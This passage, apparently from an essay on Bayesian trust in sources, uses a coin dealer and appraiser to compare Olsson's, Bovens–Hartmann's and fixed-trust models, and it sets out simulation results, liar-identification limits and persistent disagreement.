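(2/3 × 2/3) / (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 4/5

The agent now multiplies the weight on each reliability *x* by 0.6 × (1 + *x*). This raises the weight on reliabilities near 1 by about a fifth, lowers the weight on those near 0 by about two fifths, and raises the mean reliability to 0.70.

| Agent | | At the start | After one "true" | After two |
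|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson's | Belief | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| | Mean trust | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Bovens and Hartmann's | Belief | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| | Trust | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Fixed-trust | Belief | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| | Trust | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The agent's trust goes up because the second report agrees with a belief that came from the same source. Nothing outside the source has confirmed that report.

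Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, derive the general rule that an agent's trust in a source rises after a report the agent thought more probable than not, falls after one it thought less probable than not, and stays the same when its belief is exactly 0.5. The derivation assumes that a source is equally reliable about true and false hypotheses, and that whether it speaks doesn't depend on the truth or on its reliability. They also recognise that an agent that repeatedly hears the same source say "true" becomes ever more convinced. This is reasonable only if each message indicates a new, independent reason, so they suggest interpreting the messages that way.

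### Why the order of reports matters

For an agent with a fixed trust of 2/3, every "true" report doubles the odds and every "false" report halves them, so three of each return its belief to 0.5 in any order. For Olsson's agent, the order matters. Three "true" reports multiply its odds by 9.3, raising its belief to 0.90. Three "false" reports then divide the odds by only 7.4, leaving its belief at 0.56, because each contradiction lowers the agent's trust and so weakens the next one. If the "false" reports come first, its belief ends at 0.44.

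Merdes and colleagues find it hard to see this dependence on order as rational. It arises because the agent stores its belief in the hypothesis and its trust in the source separately, and so loses the connection between them. After two "true" reports, for example, the source has been right twice if the hypothesis is true and wrong twice if it is false. An agent that went back to its original priors and reconsidered all the reports together would get the same answer in any order.

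Vallinder and Olsson argue that the model does not build in confirmation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to evidence for what one already believes, because the same rules apply to reports on both sides. If the agent trusts its source, an expected report strengthens its belief and its trust, and an unexpected one weakens both. The rules do treat "true" and "false" symmetrically, but they favour early reports over late ones, as the six-report example shows, and this is a similar kind of bias.

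### What happened in the simulations

None of this rules out that the method works well enough in practice, since simplified Bayesian methods often do. Merdes and colleagues tested it with a design that Hahn and colleagues had used for Olsson's model in 2018. They took 21 base rates and 21 reliabilities, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and simulated each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. Every run had four steps:

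1. The program decides at random, according to the base rate, whether the hypothesis is true.
2. It generates ten reports from one source, each correct with a probability equal to the source's reliability.
3. The agent updates after every report.
4. The program records the squared error of the agent's final belief.

In Experiment 1, every agent started with a belief of 0.5, whatever the base rate was. A second experiment gave the agents the true base rate. The Olsson agent started with Beta(2,1) trust, and the Bovens–Hartmann agent and the fixed-trust agent started with a trust of 0.66. For comparison, another agent knew the source's true reliability.

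The two updating agents had almost identical errors, and neither did much better or worse than the fixed-trust agent. With reliable sources, the Olsson agent was slightly less accurate than the fixed-trust agent. The base rate made no difference, because for an agent that starts at 0.5, a run with a false hypothesis is the mirror image of a run with a true one.

The fixed-trust agent's average error can be calculated without a simulation. With a trust of exactly 2/3, each correct report doubles the odds it gives to the truth and each incorrect one halves them. Averaging over the possible numbers of correct reports among the ten gives these errors:

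| Source's reliability | Fixed-trust agent | Agent that knows the reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.013 |

When the source is right 80% of the time, a rough guess at its reliability adds almost no error. The fixed-trust agent gives each report slightly too little weight, but ten reports provide enough evidence to make up for this, so updating the guess would hardly improve the result. When the source is right half the time, the fixed-trust agent does worse than if it ignored the reports and stayed at 0.5, which would give an error of 0.25. When the source is right only 20% of the time, the fixed-trust agent usually ends up nearly certain of something false. The agent that knows the reliability does as well with this source as with the 80% one, because it reverses the reports.

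Updating trust also carries a risk, which Vallinder and Olsson call a "spiral of distrust". A source that is right 60% of the time will sometimes make several mistakes in a row, which can persuade the agent that the hypothesis is false and the source is anti-reliable. The agent then takes correct reports as further errors and distrusts the source even more. This can't happen to an agent with fixed trust. Von Sydow and colleagues note that if such an agent trusts a source that is right more than half the time, it becomes certain of the truth in the long run.

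Vallinder and Olsson found some support for this explanation by giving simulated inquirers too much initial trust in their own observations, which makes a spiral less likely. They measured the average gain in the probability the inquirers gave to the truth. With a true reliability of 0.6, raising initial trust from 0.6 to 0.7 increased this gain by 70%. With a true reliability of 0.8, raising initial trust from 0.8 to 0.9 increased it by only 9%, as expected if more reliable sources start fewer spirals. They consider the test inconclusive, because raising trust also has less effect as trust approaches 1.

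In later simulations, updating changed accuracy very little, and results differed on which agent was more accurate. von Sydow and colleagues gave isolated agents about five reports each, from sources with reliabilities of 0.66, 0.80 and 0.90, and the updating agents were slightly more accurate. They measured accuracy as the average belief in the truth, which penalises confident mistakes less than squared error does. In 2024, Hahn and colleagues again found surprisingly little difference in squared error, with sources that were right between 55% and 75% of the time.

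### Why a liar passes for an honest source

All the agents in Experiment 1 failed when the source was anti-reliable. This was expected of the fixed-trust agent, and of the Bovens–Hartmann agent, which cannot represent a source less accurate than chance. But the agent using Olsson's model also failed to detect habitual liars, even though the model includes them among the possible sources.

Suppose a coin is genuine, and an appraiser who is always wrong calls it a forgery ten times. An appraiser who is always right would give the same ten reports about a forged coin. The dealer calculates using only the reports and a starting belief and trust, which are the same in both cases, so the result must be the same too.

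Initial trust determines that result. The dealer starts with a 0.5 probability of forgery but trusts the appraiser a little, so the first report of "forged" makes forgery more probable than not. Each later "forged" report agrees with what the dealer already believes, so it raises the dealer's trust in the appraiser. After ten reports, an Olsson agent puts the odds of forgery at more than a million to one, while a fixed-trust agent puts them at about 1,000 to 1. The Olsson agent's mean trust has risen from 0.67 to about 0.91, even though the appraiser is never right. If the agent had learned the truth and used outcome-based updating on the same ten reports, its mean trust would have fallen to 0.15.

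The result is much the same for a liar who occasionally tells the truth. If eight of the ten reports are wrong, the two correct ones look to the agent like the mistakes of a fairly good source.

Starting with less trust doesn't solve the problem. An Olsson agent with a mean trust of exactly 0.5 gives no weight to any report, so its belief stays at 0.5, which in turn keeps its trust from changing. An agent that starts below 0.5 recognizes liars but mistakes honest sources for liars, and honest sources are presumably more common. The Bovens–Hartmann agent can start with a trust of 0.5 and still learn from reports, because that means expecting the source to be right 75% of the time, but it still cannot represent a liar.

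The dealer could tell the two appraisers apart only with outside information, such as how common forgeries are. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes 2018), which describes the published simulation code, reports that belief-based updating can do better than a fixed guess if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough.

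## The same agent given the true base rate

The simplest outside information to give the agent is the base rate. Merdes and colleagues did this in Experiment 2, which repeats Experiment 1 except that every agent's prior is the true base rate instead of 0.5. In a market where 95% of coins are genuine, the dealer now starts with a 0.95 probability that the coin is genuine. The dealer still doesn't know whether it is, or how good the appraiser is.

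The idea came from the 2018 study by Hahn and colleagues, which tried it with the Olsson agent and the fixed-trust agent. The 2020 paper reused their data and added the Bovens–Hartmann agent. It also distinguishes two things that a base rate might improve: the accuracy of the agent's belief in the hypothesis and *reachability*, the paper's term for whether an agent can in practice arrive at every degree of trust that its model allows. For example, Olsson's model allows for habitual liars, but the agent never recognised one in Experiment 1.

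### Two benchmarks

To put the results in context, Merdes and colleagues simulated two more agents. One ignores every report and always answers with the base rate, *b*. The hypothesis is true in a share *b* of cases, where this agent's squared error is (1 − *b*)², and false in the rest, where its error is *b*². Its average error is therefore:

*b* × (1 − *b*)² + (1 − *b*) × *b*² = *b*(1 − *b*)

This error is 0.25 at a base rate of 0.5, 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.0475 at 0.95. It averages about 0.16 over the 21 base rates in the experiment, compared with 0.25 for an agent that always answers 0.5. Knowing the base rate therefore reduces the average error by more than a third before the agent receives any reports.

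The other agent knows both the base rate and the source's reliability, and applies Bayes' rule to the reports. No method has a lower expected squared error, as Hahn and colleagues noted in 2024. With a base rate of 0.95 and a source that is right 80% of the time, the agent's average error after ten reports is about 0.005. If the agent knew the reliability but started from even odds, its error would be 0.013. When the source answers at random, the agent learns nothing from the reports and its error is also *b*(1 − *b*).

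The second of these two agents sets a lower limit on error, but the first does not set an upper limit, although Merdes and colleagues write that the two "essentially span the range of possible performance". An agent that trusts the wrong source can do worse than one that ignores every source. For example, if a fixed-trust agent knows the base rate is 0.95 and hears ten reports from a source that answers at random, its average error is about 0.10, roughly twice what it would have been if the agent had ignored the source.

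### Trust improves most where it is needed least

In Experiment 1, Olsson's agent ended with the same mean trust, about 0.91, in a source that was always right and in one that was always wrong. In Experiment 2, when the base rate was near 0 or 1, the agent's trust came close to the source's real reliability across the whole range of reliabilities, including those below one half.

An agent that is nearly certain of the answer can check the reports against it, so belief-based updating is almost the same as outcome-based updating. If the base rate is exactly 1, the agent starts certain that the hypothesis is true, and after ten reports its mean trust is (correct reports + 2)/13. For sources with reliabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, this averages 0.92, 0.77, 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15. These figures differ slightly from the real reliabilities because the agent's initial trust still affects its estimates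 after only ten reports.

However, this agent gains nothing from judging the source well, because it knew the truth before the source reported anything and its squared error was already zero. Merdes and colleagues acknowledge that the models become trivial when a prior is exactly 0 or 1. Close to those values, the agent can still learn a little about the hypothesis, but the base rate alone already gives a low average error.

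The Bovens–Hartmann agent's trust improved less, because the lowest opinion it can form of a source is that it answers at random.

### Ten reports of a forgery

A single run shows what happens between these extremes. Suppose 95% of the coins on the market are genuine, and an appraiser says that one of them is forged. The dealer uses Olsson's model with the usual starting trust, which has a mean of 2/3. The dealer's new probability that the coin is genuine is:

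(1/3 × 0.95) / (1/3 × 0.95 + 2/3 × 0.05) = 0.905

The report also lowers the dealer's mean trust in the appraiser from 0.67 to 0.52. The dealer thought an appraiser who is always wrong had a 0.95 chance of saying "forged", and one who is always right only a 0.05 chance. For an appraiser of reliability *x*, the chance was 0.95 − 0.9*x*. Multiplying the weight on each reliability by this chance, then rescaling, gives the new mean.

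At a trust of 0.52, the dealer considers the appraiser barely more reliable than chance, so a second "forged" lowers the probability that the coin is genuine only from 0.905 to 0.896. The dealer still thinks the coin is probably genuine, so the second report looks like another mistake, and mean trust falls to 0.43. The dealer now expects the appraiser to be wrong more often than right, so a third "forged" counts as evidence that the coin is genuine.

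| Reports of "forged" so far | Probability that the coin is genuine | Mean trust in the appraiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.16 |

If the coin is genuine, the appraiser was wrong ten times, and the dealer has done very well to notice this without ever learning the truth about the coin. A dealer who did learn the truth and counted the mistakes would end with almost the same mean trust, 0.15.

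Suppose the coin is one of the 5% that are forged, and the appraiser is always right. The dealer hears the same ten reports and does the same calculation, so he wrongly becomes almost certain that the coin is genuine and the appraiser is a liar. A dealer who started from 0.5, as in Experiment 1, would have correctly believed the appraiser.

This explains the most surprising result of Experiment 2. When sources were very reliable and base rates were extreme, Olsson's agent did worse with the base rate than without it. It also did worse than the other two agents given the base rate.

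Hahn and colleagues (2024) say that misjudging how good the evidence is does little lasting harm if the pieces of evidence are independent and the agent is right about which way each one points. The fixed-trust agent assumes that every source is right two times out of three. This is often inaccurate, but it gets the direction right for any source better than chance. Olsson's dealer violates the condition by getting the direction wrong from the third report onwards.

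The base rate does give the dealer a good reason to doubt the appraiser, but the dealer doubts too much, partly because of updating on one report at a time. Consider a dealer with the same starting opinions who judges all ten reports together. Given the dealer's initial trust in the appraiser, ten reports of forgery have a probability of 1/66 if the coin is genuine (the appraiser is wrong every time) and 1/6 if it is forged (the appraiser is right every time). The reports therefore divide the odds that the coin is genuine by 11, from 19 to 1 down to about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 0.63. The dealer who updates after each report ends at odds of more than 26,000 to 1 that it is genuine.

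The difference arises because the step-by-step dealer stores belief and trust separately. It distrusts the appraiser only because it believes the coin is genuine, yet it uses that distrust to strengthen the belief, and the stronger belief to deepen the distrust. If the dealer has a strong prior, this loop can make it distrust anyone who disagrees.

### What the base rate does to each agent's accuracy

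The fixed-trust agent uses the base rate only as a starting point for its belief. The two updating agents also use it to judge the source. The effect of judging the source this way is easy to calculate when the source always gives the same answer. The table gives average squared errors after ten reports, with a base rate of 0.95 and initial trust of 2/3.

| Agent | Source always right | Source always wrong |
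|---|---|---|
| Olsson's, starting from 0.5 | below 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Olsson's, given the base rate | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Bovens and Hartmann's, given the base rate | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Fixed-trust, given the base rate | below 0.001 | 0.97 |
| Answers with the base rate alone | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Knows the base rate and the reliability | 0 | 0 |

The base rate helps most in the right-hand column, where it cuts the Olsson agent's error from 1.00 to 0.05. The gains in the simulations also came mainly with anti-reliable sources. The informed Olsson agent did noticeably better than the other two with these sources, and Merdes and colleagues attribute its lead over the Bovens–Hartmann agent to its ability to represent sources that are usually wrong.

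The Bovens–Hartmann agent responds to ten reports of "forged" by losing trust in the appraiser. Its trust falls from 0.67 to 0.17 after the first report and 0.08 after the second, and by the tenth it treats the appraiser's answers as almost pure noise. Its probability that the coin is genuine drops to 0.79 after one report and then levels off at about 0.65. This limits how far a liar can mislead the agent, but it also means that even a perfect appraiser cannot convince it that a coin is forged.

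The fixed-trust agent is at the other extreme. Ten reports of "forged" divide its odds by 1,024, which is more than enough to overcome a prior of 0.95, so it believes the reports whether they come from the perfect appraiser or the liar.

The informed Olsson agent has the same error in both columns because it ends up nearly certain that the coin is genuine, whichever answer it hears ten times. If it hears "genuine", it agrees, and if it hears "forged", it concludes that the appraiser is a liar. Its error is slightly higher than that of the agent that ignores the appraiser, because it is wrong equally often but more confident. Merdes and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. At extreme base rates, both updating agents rely so heavily on their expectations that "they virtually ignore the data".

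The agent's trust looks much better than its beliefs, but it misjudges the appraiser who is always right on forged coins, and only on those, which are the only coins where it needed the appraiser's help. Averaged across many coins, its mean trust is about 0.88 in this appraiser and 0.20 in the one who is always wrong, a large improvement on 0.91 for both. The 0.88 combines a trust of 0.92 when the coin is genuine with 0.16 when it is forged.

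Merdes and colleagues also check whether each agent's final belief, averaged over many runs, equals the base rate, as it should if the agent draws the right conclusions. The informed Olsson agent fails this check here because its average belief is almost 1 instead of 0.95. An agent can pass without learning anything, though, since the agent that ignores every report passes perfectly.

Whether the base rate makes Olsson's agent more accurate depends on how common liars are. Suppose every appraiser is either always right or always wrong. Without the base rate, the agent believes all of them, so its average error is about equal to the share of liars. With a base rate of 0.95, its error is 0.05 whatever that share is. The base rate therefore helps only if more than one appraiser in 20 is a liar. Merdes and colleagues make the related point that if systematic liars are rare, an agent designed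 to rule them out from the start may hold more accurate beliefs, because it never mistakes an honest source for a liar.

The fixed-trust agent faces no such trade-off with good sources. When the source is right 80% of the time and the base rate is 0.95, knowing the base rate lowers this agent's average error from 0.015 to about 0.009, entirely because the agent starts with a better belief.

### Base rates near one half

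A true base rate of 0.5 makes no difference to any of these agents, including the one that knows the source's reliability. They all started from 0.5 in Experiment 1, so giving them the base rate leaves their prior unchanged, and they respond to the same reports in the same way. Knowing that exactly half of all coins are forged is real knowledge, but it leads to the same prior as having no idea how many are.

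Olsson's agent needs a base rate well away from one half before it can recognise even the most consistent liar. Suppose 75% of coins are genuine and the appraiser repeatedly calls a genuine one forged. The first two reports lower the dealer's probability that the coin is genuine from 0.75 to 0.60 and then to 0.50. The dealer then cannot judge the third report, so it leaves trust in the appraiser unchanged, but it still lowers the probability to about 0.42. The dealer now thinks the coin is probably forged, so every later report of "forged" makes the appraiser look more reliable.

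With a base rate of 0.80, the next value in the experiment, the dealer's belief that the coin is genuine never falls below one half. After ten reports of "forged", that belief is still about 0.56, and mean trust is slightly below 0.5. The dealer avoids believing the false reports but hardly detects that the source is lying. The model treats true and false hypotheses symmetrically, so the same happens when genuine coins are rare. For base rates from 0.25 to 0.75, a source that is always wrong fools the agent every time.

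These calculations help explain why, in Experiment 2, von Sydow and colleagues found that error stayed high across "huge areas of the parameter space" for both the updating agent and the fixed-trust agent. Merdes and colleagues likewise conclude that the base rate did not give Olsson's agent reachability in general, since in many settings it still could not learn that a source was anti-reliable. Hahn and colleagues also mention conditions "where no strategy will help" in the abstract of their 2018 study.

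### How much better is "somewhat better"?

The three publications that describe these simulations sum up the benefit of prior knowledge in different ways. Von Sydow and colleagues (2019) say that it led to "somewhat better results". That fairly summarizes the whole grid of settings but leaves out that some results got worse. They count the finding among the more hopeful signs for belief-based updating, because the updating agent did somewhat better than the fixed-trust agent and its trust was more accurate. They add that the updating agent's results were "not good enough to elicit enthusiasm".

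The grid also favours the updating agent, because it gives as much space to sources that are usually wrong as to sources that are usually right, and the agent's advantage is mainly with those that are usually wrong. The sources people meet are presumably right more often than wrong. A grid weighted towards such sources would show a smaller advantage, and might show none for extreme base rates.

In 2020, Merdes and colleagues called the gains in accuracy "limited", which is closer to the evidence. They found it hard to foresee that "considerable advance knowledge" of the hypothesis would improve trust but do comparatively little for accuracy. The 2019 paper describes the same information as "some" prior knowledge. Both can be right, because a base rate of 0.95 nearly settles the question before the source reports anything, while a base rate of 0.5 favors neither answer.

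In the notes to the 2018 simulation code, Merdes says the benefit depends on the background knowledge being accurate enough. Experiment 2 doesn't test this condition in the most obvious way, which would be to give an agent a wrong base rate. Every prior matches the true frequency exactly, yet the agent sometimes does worse than it would have without one. An accurate base rate can be useless at 0.5, and at 0.95 it can lead the dealer to dismiss an honest appraiser.

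The condition makes more sense if it concerns the agent's belief about the particular case. An agent that judges a source by its own opinion of a coin needs to be right about that coin. With a base rate of 0.95, the dealer's opinion is right for 19 coins out of 20. For the other coin, the dealer could correct the mistake only by believing the appraiser, but the base rate gives the dealer a reason not to.

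## Why reports alone cannot tell an honest source from a consistent liar

Updating on one report at a time, which Merdes and colleagues call the "local" treatment, explains only part of the dealer's trouble. They consider only the exact, or "global", treatment fully rational by Bayesian standards. It takes all the reports together, and it removes the dependence on order and most of the overconfidence. But it still can't distinguish an honest source from a consistent liar, because the reports don't contain that information.

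### Two explanations for the same reports

Suppose an appraiser examines one coin repeatedly, with independent errors, and says "forged" 80% of the time. The coin may be forged and the appraiser right 80% of the time, or the coin may be genuine and the appraiser right only 20% of the time.

Take any sequence with *k* reports of "forged" and *m* reports of "genuine". If the coin is forged and the appraiser's reliability is *r*, the sequence has this probability:

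*r*^*k* × (1 − *r*)^*m*

If the coin is genuine and the reliability is 1 − *r*, the appraiser says "forged" only by mistake, again with probability *r*. The sequence therefore has the same probability as before. This holds for sequences of any length, so no number of reports can favour one explanation over the other. We can learn from the reports how often the appraiser says "forged", but not whether the coin is forged or how reliable the appraiser is.

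### The exact calculation

An exact agent averages the probability of the whole sequence over every reliability it considers possible. It does this once on the assumption that the coin is forged and once on the assumption that it is genuine, and the ratio of the two averages multiplies its prior odds. For an agent with Beta(2,1) trust, the ratio simplifies to:

(*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

Ten unanimous reports of "forged" therefore move this agent's odds from even to 11 to 1. The table compares this agent with the two agents from the simulations that start with the same mean trust.

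| Reports | Exact agent | Trust fixed at 2/3 | Olsson's, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "forged" | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Two "forged" | 3 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Three "forged" | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 9.3 to 1 |
| Three "forged", then three "genuine" | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Ten "forged" | 11 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | over a million to 1 |

The exact agent is cautious because each further report of "forged" is weaker evidence than the last. The first doubles the agent's odds that the coin is forged. After nine such reports, the appraiser has been right every time if the coin is forged and wrong every time if it is genuine. The agent therefore expects a tenth "forged" with probability 11/12 if the coin is forged and 10/12 if it is genuine, so hearing it multiplies the odds by only 11/10.

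Ten appraisers who each say "forged" once would be much more convincing. If their reliabilities are independent, each report doubles the agent's odds, so ten reports bring them to 1,024 to 1. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) gives the formula for any number of sources and any Beta distribution, and counts copied reports only once.

If the exact agent starts from even odds, its probability that the coin is forged is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 2), which is Laplace's rule for the balls in the urn. This agent always assigns the same probability to the coin being forged as to the next report being "forged".

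### What endless reports would settle

Now suppose the reports never stop, and a fraction *f* of them say "forged". If the coin is forged, only a reliability very close to *f* could have produced this record. If it is genuine, only a reliability very close to 1 − *f* could have. By the symmetry, the record supports these two possibilities equally, so its effect cancels and leaves only what the agent thought beforehand. With *g*(*x*) as the density that the agent's initial trust assigns to reliability *x*:

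final odds = prior odds × *g*(*f*) / *g*(1 − *f*)

*Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) proves a more general version, in which the agent can hold different opinions about the source's accuracy on true hypotheses and on false ones.

With Beta(2,1) trust, the ratio *g*(*f*)/*g*(1 − *f*) is *f*/(1 − *f*). If 66% of the reports say "forged", the ratio is 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. An agent that started from even odds then approaches a probability of 0.66 for "forged" but never exceeds it, however many reports arrive in this proportion. After 100 reports, its probability is 0.657, while the agent with trust fixed at 2/3 has odds of about four billion to one.

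Perfect consistency is an exception, because Beta(2,1) has a density of zero at a reliability of exactly 0. An agent that hears only "forged" keeps growing more confident, reaching odds of 1,001 to 1 after a thousand reports. A liar who always lies therefore still convinces the exact agent, but far more slowly than the other agents.

### What could separate the two explanations

An agent can favor one of the two explanations if it knows something besides the reports. A base rate away from one half makes one of them more probable from the start, but the advantage is limited. Suppose 5% of coins are forged, and an appraiser gives an endless series of reports on one coin, 80% of which say "forged". If the agent's trust in the appraiser follows a Beta(2,1) distribution, the reports multiply the odds of forgery by four, which raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.17. If the agent instead considers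 all reliabilities equally probable, the reports don't change its belief about the coin, but it becomes 95% sure that the appraiser is right only 20% of the time.

Ruling out liars beforehand is much more powerful. If *g* is zero below one half, the formula divides by zero whenever most reports say "forged", and the agent becomes certain that the majority is right. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that anyone who excludes reliabilities below one half expects to learn the truth, even without knowing how good the source is. The exact version of Bovens and Hartmann's model also excludes liars. With a starting trust of 2/3, ten unanimous reports take the agent from even odds to 2,049 to 1, but ten reports from a perfect liar would move it just as far toward the false answer. Allowing even a small chance of a liar limits the agent's confidence. An agent that is 99% sure the appraiser is right 80%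 of the time, and gives the other 1% to a reliability of 20%, can never go beyond 99 to 1, however many reports such an appraiser makes.

Known error rates can also break the symmetry if they are unequal. Suppose the dealer knows that this appraiser wrongly calls a genuine coin forged 5% of the time, but has no idea what share of forgeries the appraiser catches. From a long record with 30% "forged", the dealer can conclude that the coin is forged, even though the appraiser misses most forgeries, because a genuine coin would have produced about 5%. Error rates that are unequal but unknown make things worse, because they allow a third explanation, that the appraiser says "forged" 80% of the time whatever the coin is. Huang (2026), in *Learning About Informativeness*, studies whether an observer can discover that a source is uninformative, and has to assume that no fake source perfectly mimics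 an informative one.

The remaining solution is to get evidence that doesn't depend on the appraiser's reports. If the dealer ran one test with a known reliability of 70%, the result would multiply the odds by 7/3 or 3/7, much like a change in the base rate. Enough independent tests would settle both the question about the coin and how reliable the appraiser is.

The tests can be imperfect if the dealer knows their error rates. Suppose a laboratory is right 90% of the time about both forged and genuine coins, and its mistakes are unrelated to the appraiser's. Over many coins, it confirms 74% of those the appraiser calls forged. Then 80% of those coins must actually be forged, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) proves more generally that noisy feedback can still reveal how messages relate to the truth, provided that its error rates allow someone to reverse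 the calculation.

In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) tested agents that combined an adviser's suggestions with their own observations. In one game, the agent pursued a target on a grid without always knowing where the target was, and the adviser suggested moves. The agent kept a probability for every combination of situation and adviser quality, so it preserved the connection between belief and trust that Olsson's agent loses.

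Without advice, an agent scored −10.7 on average. With a poor adviser, an agent that always obeyed scored −13.7, while the learning agent and an agent that knew the adviser's quality both scored −8.0. With a good adviser, the learning agent and the agent that knew the adviser's quality both scored −2.8. In a second game, an agent that mistook a poor adviser for a good one scored 15.0, while an agent without advice scored 21.6 and the learning agent scored 23.6.

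These agents had a second advantage, however, because the five adviser types they considered ranged from random at worst to nearly perfect. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well independent observation would work against an adviser who might be hostile.

Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, model a learner who relies on a restricted set of sources and cannot check the facts. The learner starts 60% confident in a view on which its favoured source is trustworthy. Each new instalment from that source has a probability of 0.8 on that view and 0.2 on the rival one. Three instalments raise the learner's confidence to about 99%, and the learner comes to discount testimony from other sources. Instalments that only repeat earlier ones can have the same effect.

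### Which priors wash out?

Merdes and colleagues object that in the exact model, enough evidence "washes out" the prior on the hypothesis but not the prior on reliability. Bayesians often answer worries about subjective priors by saying that enough evidence makes those priors irrelevant. The limiting formula supports the objection about reliability, because the ratio *g*(*f*)/*g*(1 − *f*) remains in it however long the reports continue.

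But the contrast they draw with the hypothesis fails in the same model. The prior odds on the hypothesis are also in the formula, and they stop mattering only if the ratio is zero or infinite, as when the agent has ruled out liars. Otherwise, if one dealer starts at even odds and another at 1 to 9, the first dealer's odds will always be nine times the second's. Much of the prior on reliability, however, does become irrelevant. Two agents who agree on the ratio of the prior at *f* to the prior at 1 − *f* will reach the same conclusion, even if they disagree about every other reliability.

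As Gustafson (2020) describes in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, when the data depend on only part of what an agent wants to know, no data can change the agent's opinion about the rest conditional on that part. Before hearing any reports, the dealer could list how probable forgery would be for each possible rate of "forged" reports. The dealer learns from the reports only which entry in the list applies.

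Gustafson's example is a survey in which 699 people tested negative for HIV, 52 tested positive and 36 results were missing. The share with HIV is at least 6.6%, if none of the 36 had the virus, and at most 11.2%, if all of them did. A larger survey with the same proportion missing would leave the same gap. Assuming results went missing at random closes the gap, but we can't test this assumption with the survey data.

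An agent can also treat such an assumption as possible rather than certain. Gustafson compared an investigator who gave it a probability of one half with one who didn't make it at all. With unlimited data, the first investigator's typical error was 16% lower than the second's if the assumption held in half of all cases, and 12% higher if it never held. Background knowledge that an agent can't check against the evidence may therefore improve accuracy, depending on how often it is true.

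### Does the exact agent learn about its source?

Merdes and colleagues also make the stronger criticism that the exact model provides no procedure for updating reliability, and that any learning about reliability is "arguably epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the agent's belief in the hypothesis. Their reason is that the agent gets the same answer whether it considers the reports together or one by one, and could reach that answer from its initial priors without ever revising its trust.

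The equivalence doesn't support that conclusion. Every exact Bayesian calculation gives the same answer whether it is done in one step or many, even when the agent plainly learns. The agent could skip computing its intermediate beliefs about the coin as easily as its intermediate trust. Earlier reports also change the weight of later ones, which is why the tenth report of "forged" shifts the exact agent's beliefs much less than the first.

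After ten reports of "forged", the agent's trust in the source depends on what it assumes about the coin. Its mean trust would be 0.92 if it knew that the coin was forged and 0.15 if it knew that the coin was genuine. Its overall mean trust has risen from 0.67 to 0.86, but that figure is an average over these two very different cases.

The revised trust also matters for other questions. Suppose the same appraiser calls a second coin forged, and the dealer had even odds on that coin before the report. The report raises the odds of forgery to about 6 to 1, but the same report from an unfamiliar appraiser would have raised them only to 2 to 1. Merdes and colleagues describe the problem partly as estimating how far to trust a source's further reports, and the exact agent does this. Its estimate may be badly wrong, since a perfect liar would have earned the same trust. In that case the agent has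 failed to identify the source's reliability, though it has still updated its opinion.

They also doubt that real agents could use the exact method, because an agent can't foresee everything a source might say and would have to remember every past report. This objection is weak for a single question. The order of reports doesn't matter, so the agent needs only two running totals. Alternatively, it can keep separate trust distributions for the cases where the hypothesis is true and where it is false, and update both after each report. The amount of computation grows quickly when many sources report on many related questions, so simulations of social networks usually simplify the method.

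### Disagreement that never ends

If the influence of priors doesn't fade as reports accumulate, people who hear the same reports may never agree. Acemoglu and colleagues proved this for two Bayesians who give some weight to every possible reliability. Each is certain in advance of never fully learning the truth. If they have the same opinion of the source but different priors on the hypothesis, each is also certain that the two of them will disagree forever.

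The dealers who start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 that a coin is forged both have Beta(2,1) trust in the appraiser. When 66% of the reports say "forged", they end at 0.66 and 0.18, so the gap between them grows from 0.40 to 0.48. Disagreeing about the coin can also lead dealers to disagree about the appraiser. For example, two other dealers start with forgery probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and both consider all reliabilities equally probable. After an endless series of reports in which 80% say "forged", their forgery probabilities are unchanged, but their mean trust has moved from 0.5 to 0.74 for the first dealer and 0.26 for the second.

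Both dealers nevertheless expect 80% of future reports to say "forged". A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that Bayesians who agree on which events have zero probability will eventually make the same predictions. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) point out that their own result is compatible with this theorem. The theorem is about predictions of what the source will say next, so it doesn't guarantee that the dealers will agree on whether the coin is forged.

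The 2016 paper shows that two people can each be nearly sure how to read a source and still not come close to agreeing. Suppose one person is 99% sure that a source's reliability is within 0.01 of 0.7, and another is 99% sure that it is within 0.01 of 0.8. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all reliabilities. If 70% of reports say "true", the first person's odds that the hypothesis is true rise by a factor of almost 5,000. The second person considers that percentage equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false, and so returns to their prior. Each person expects to learn the truth and expects the other to fail to learn it.

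Making both people even more certain doesn't by itself remove the problem, because the outcome depends on how quickly their densities fall off away from the reliability they expect. They will still come to agree if the densities fall as steeply as a normal distribution, but they may not if the densities have long tails. Even with long tails, the two can nearly agree for a long time before drifting apart.

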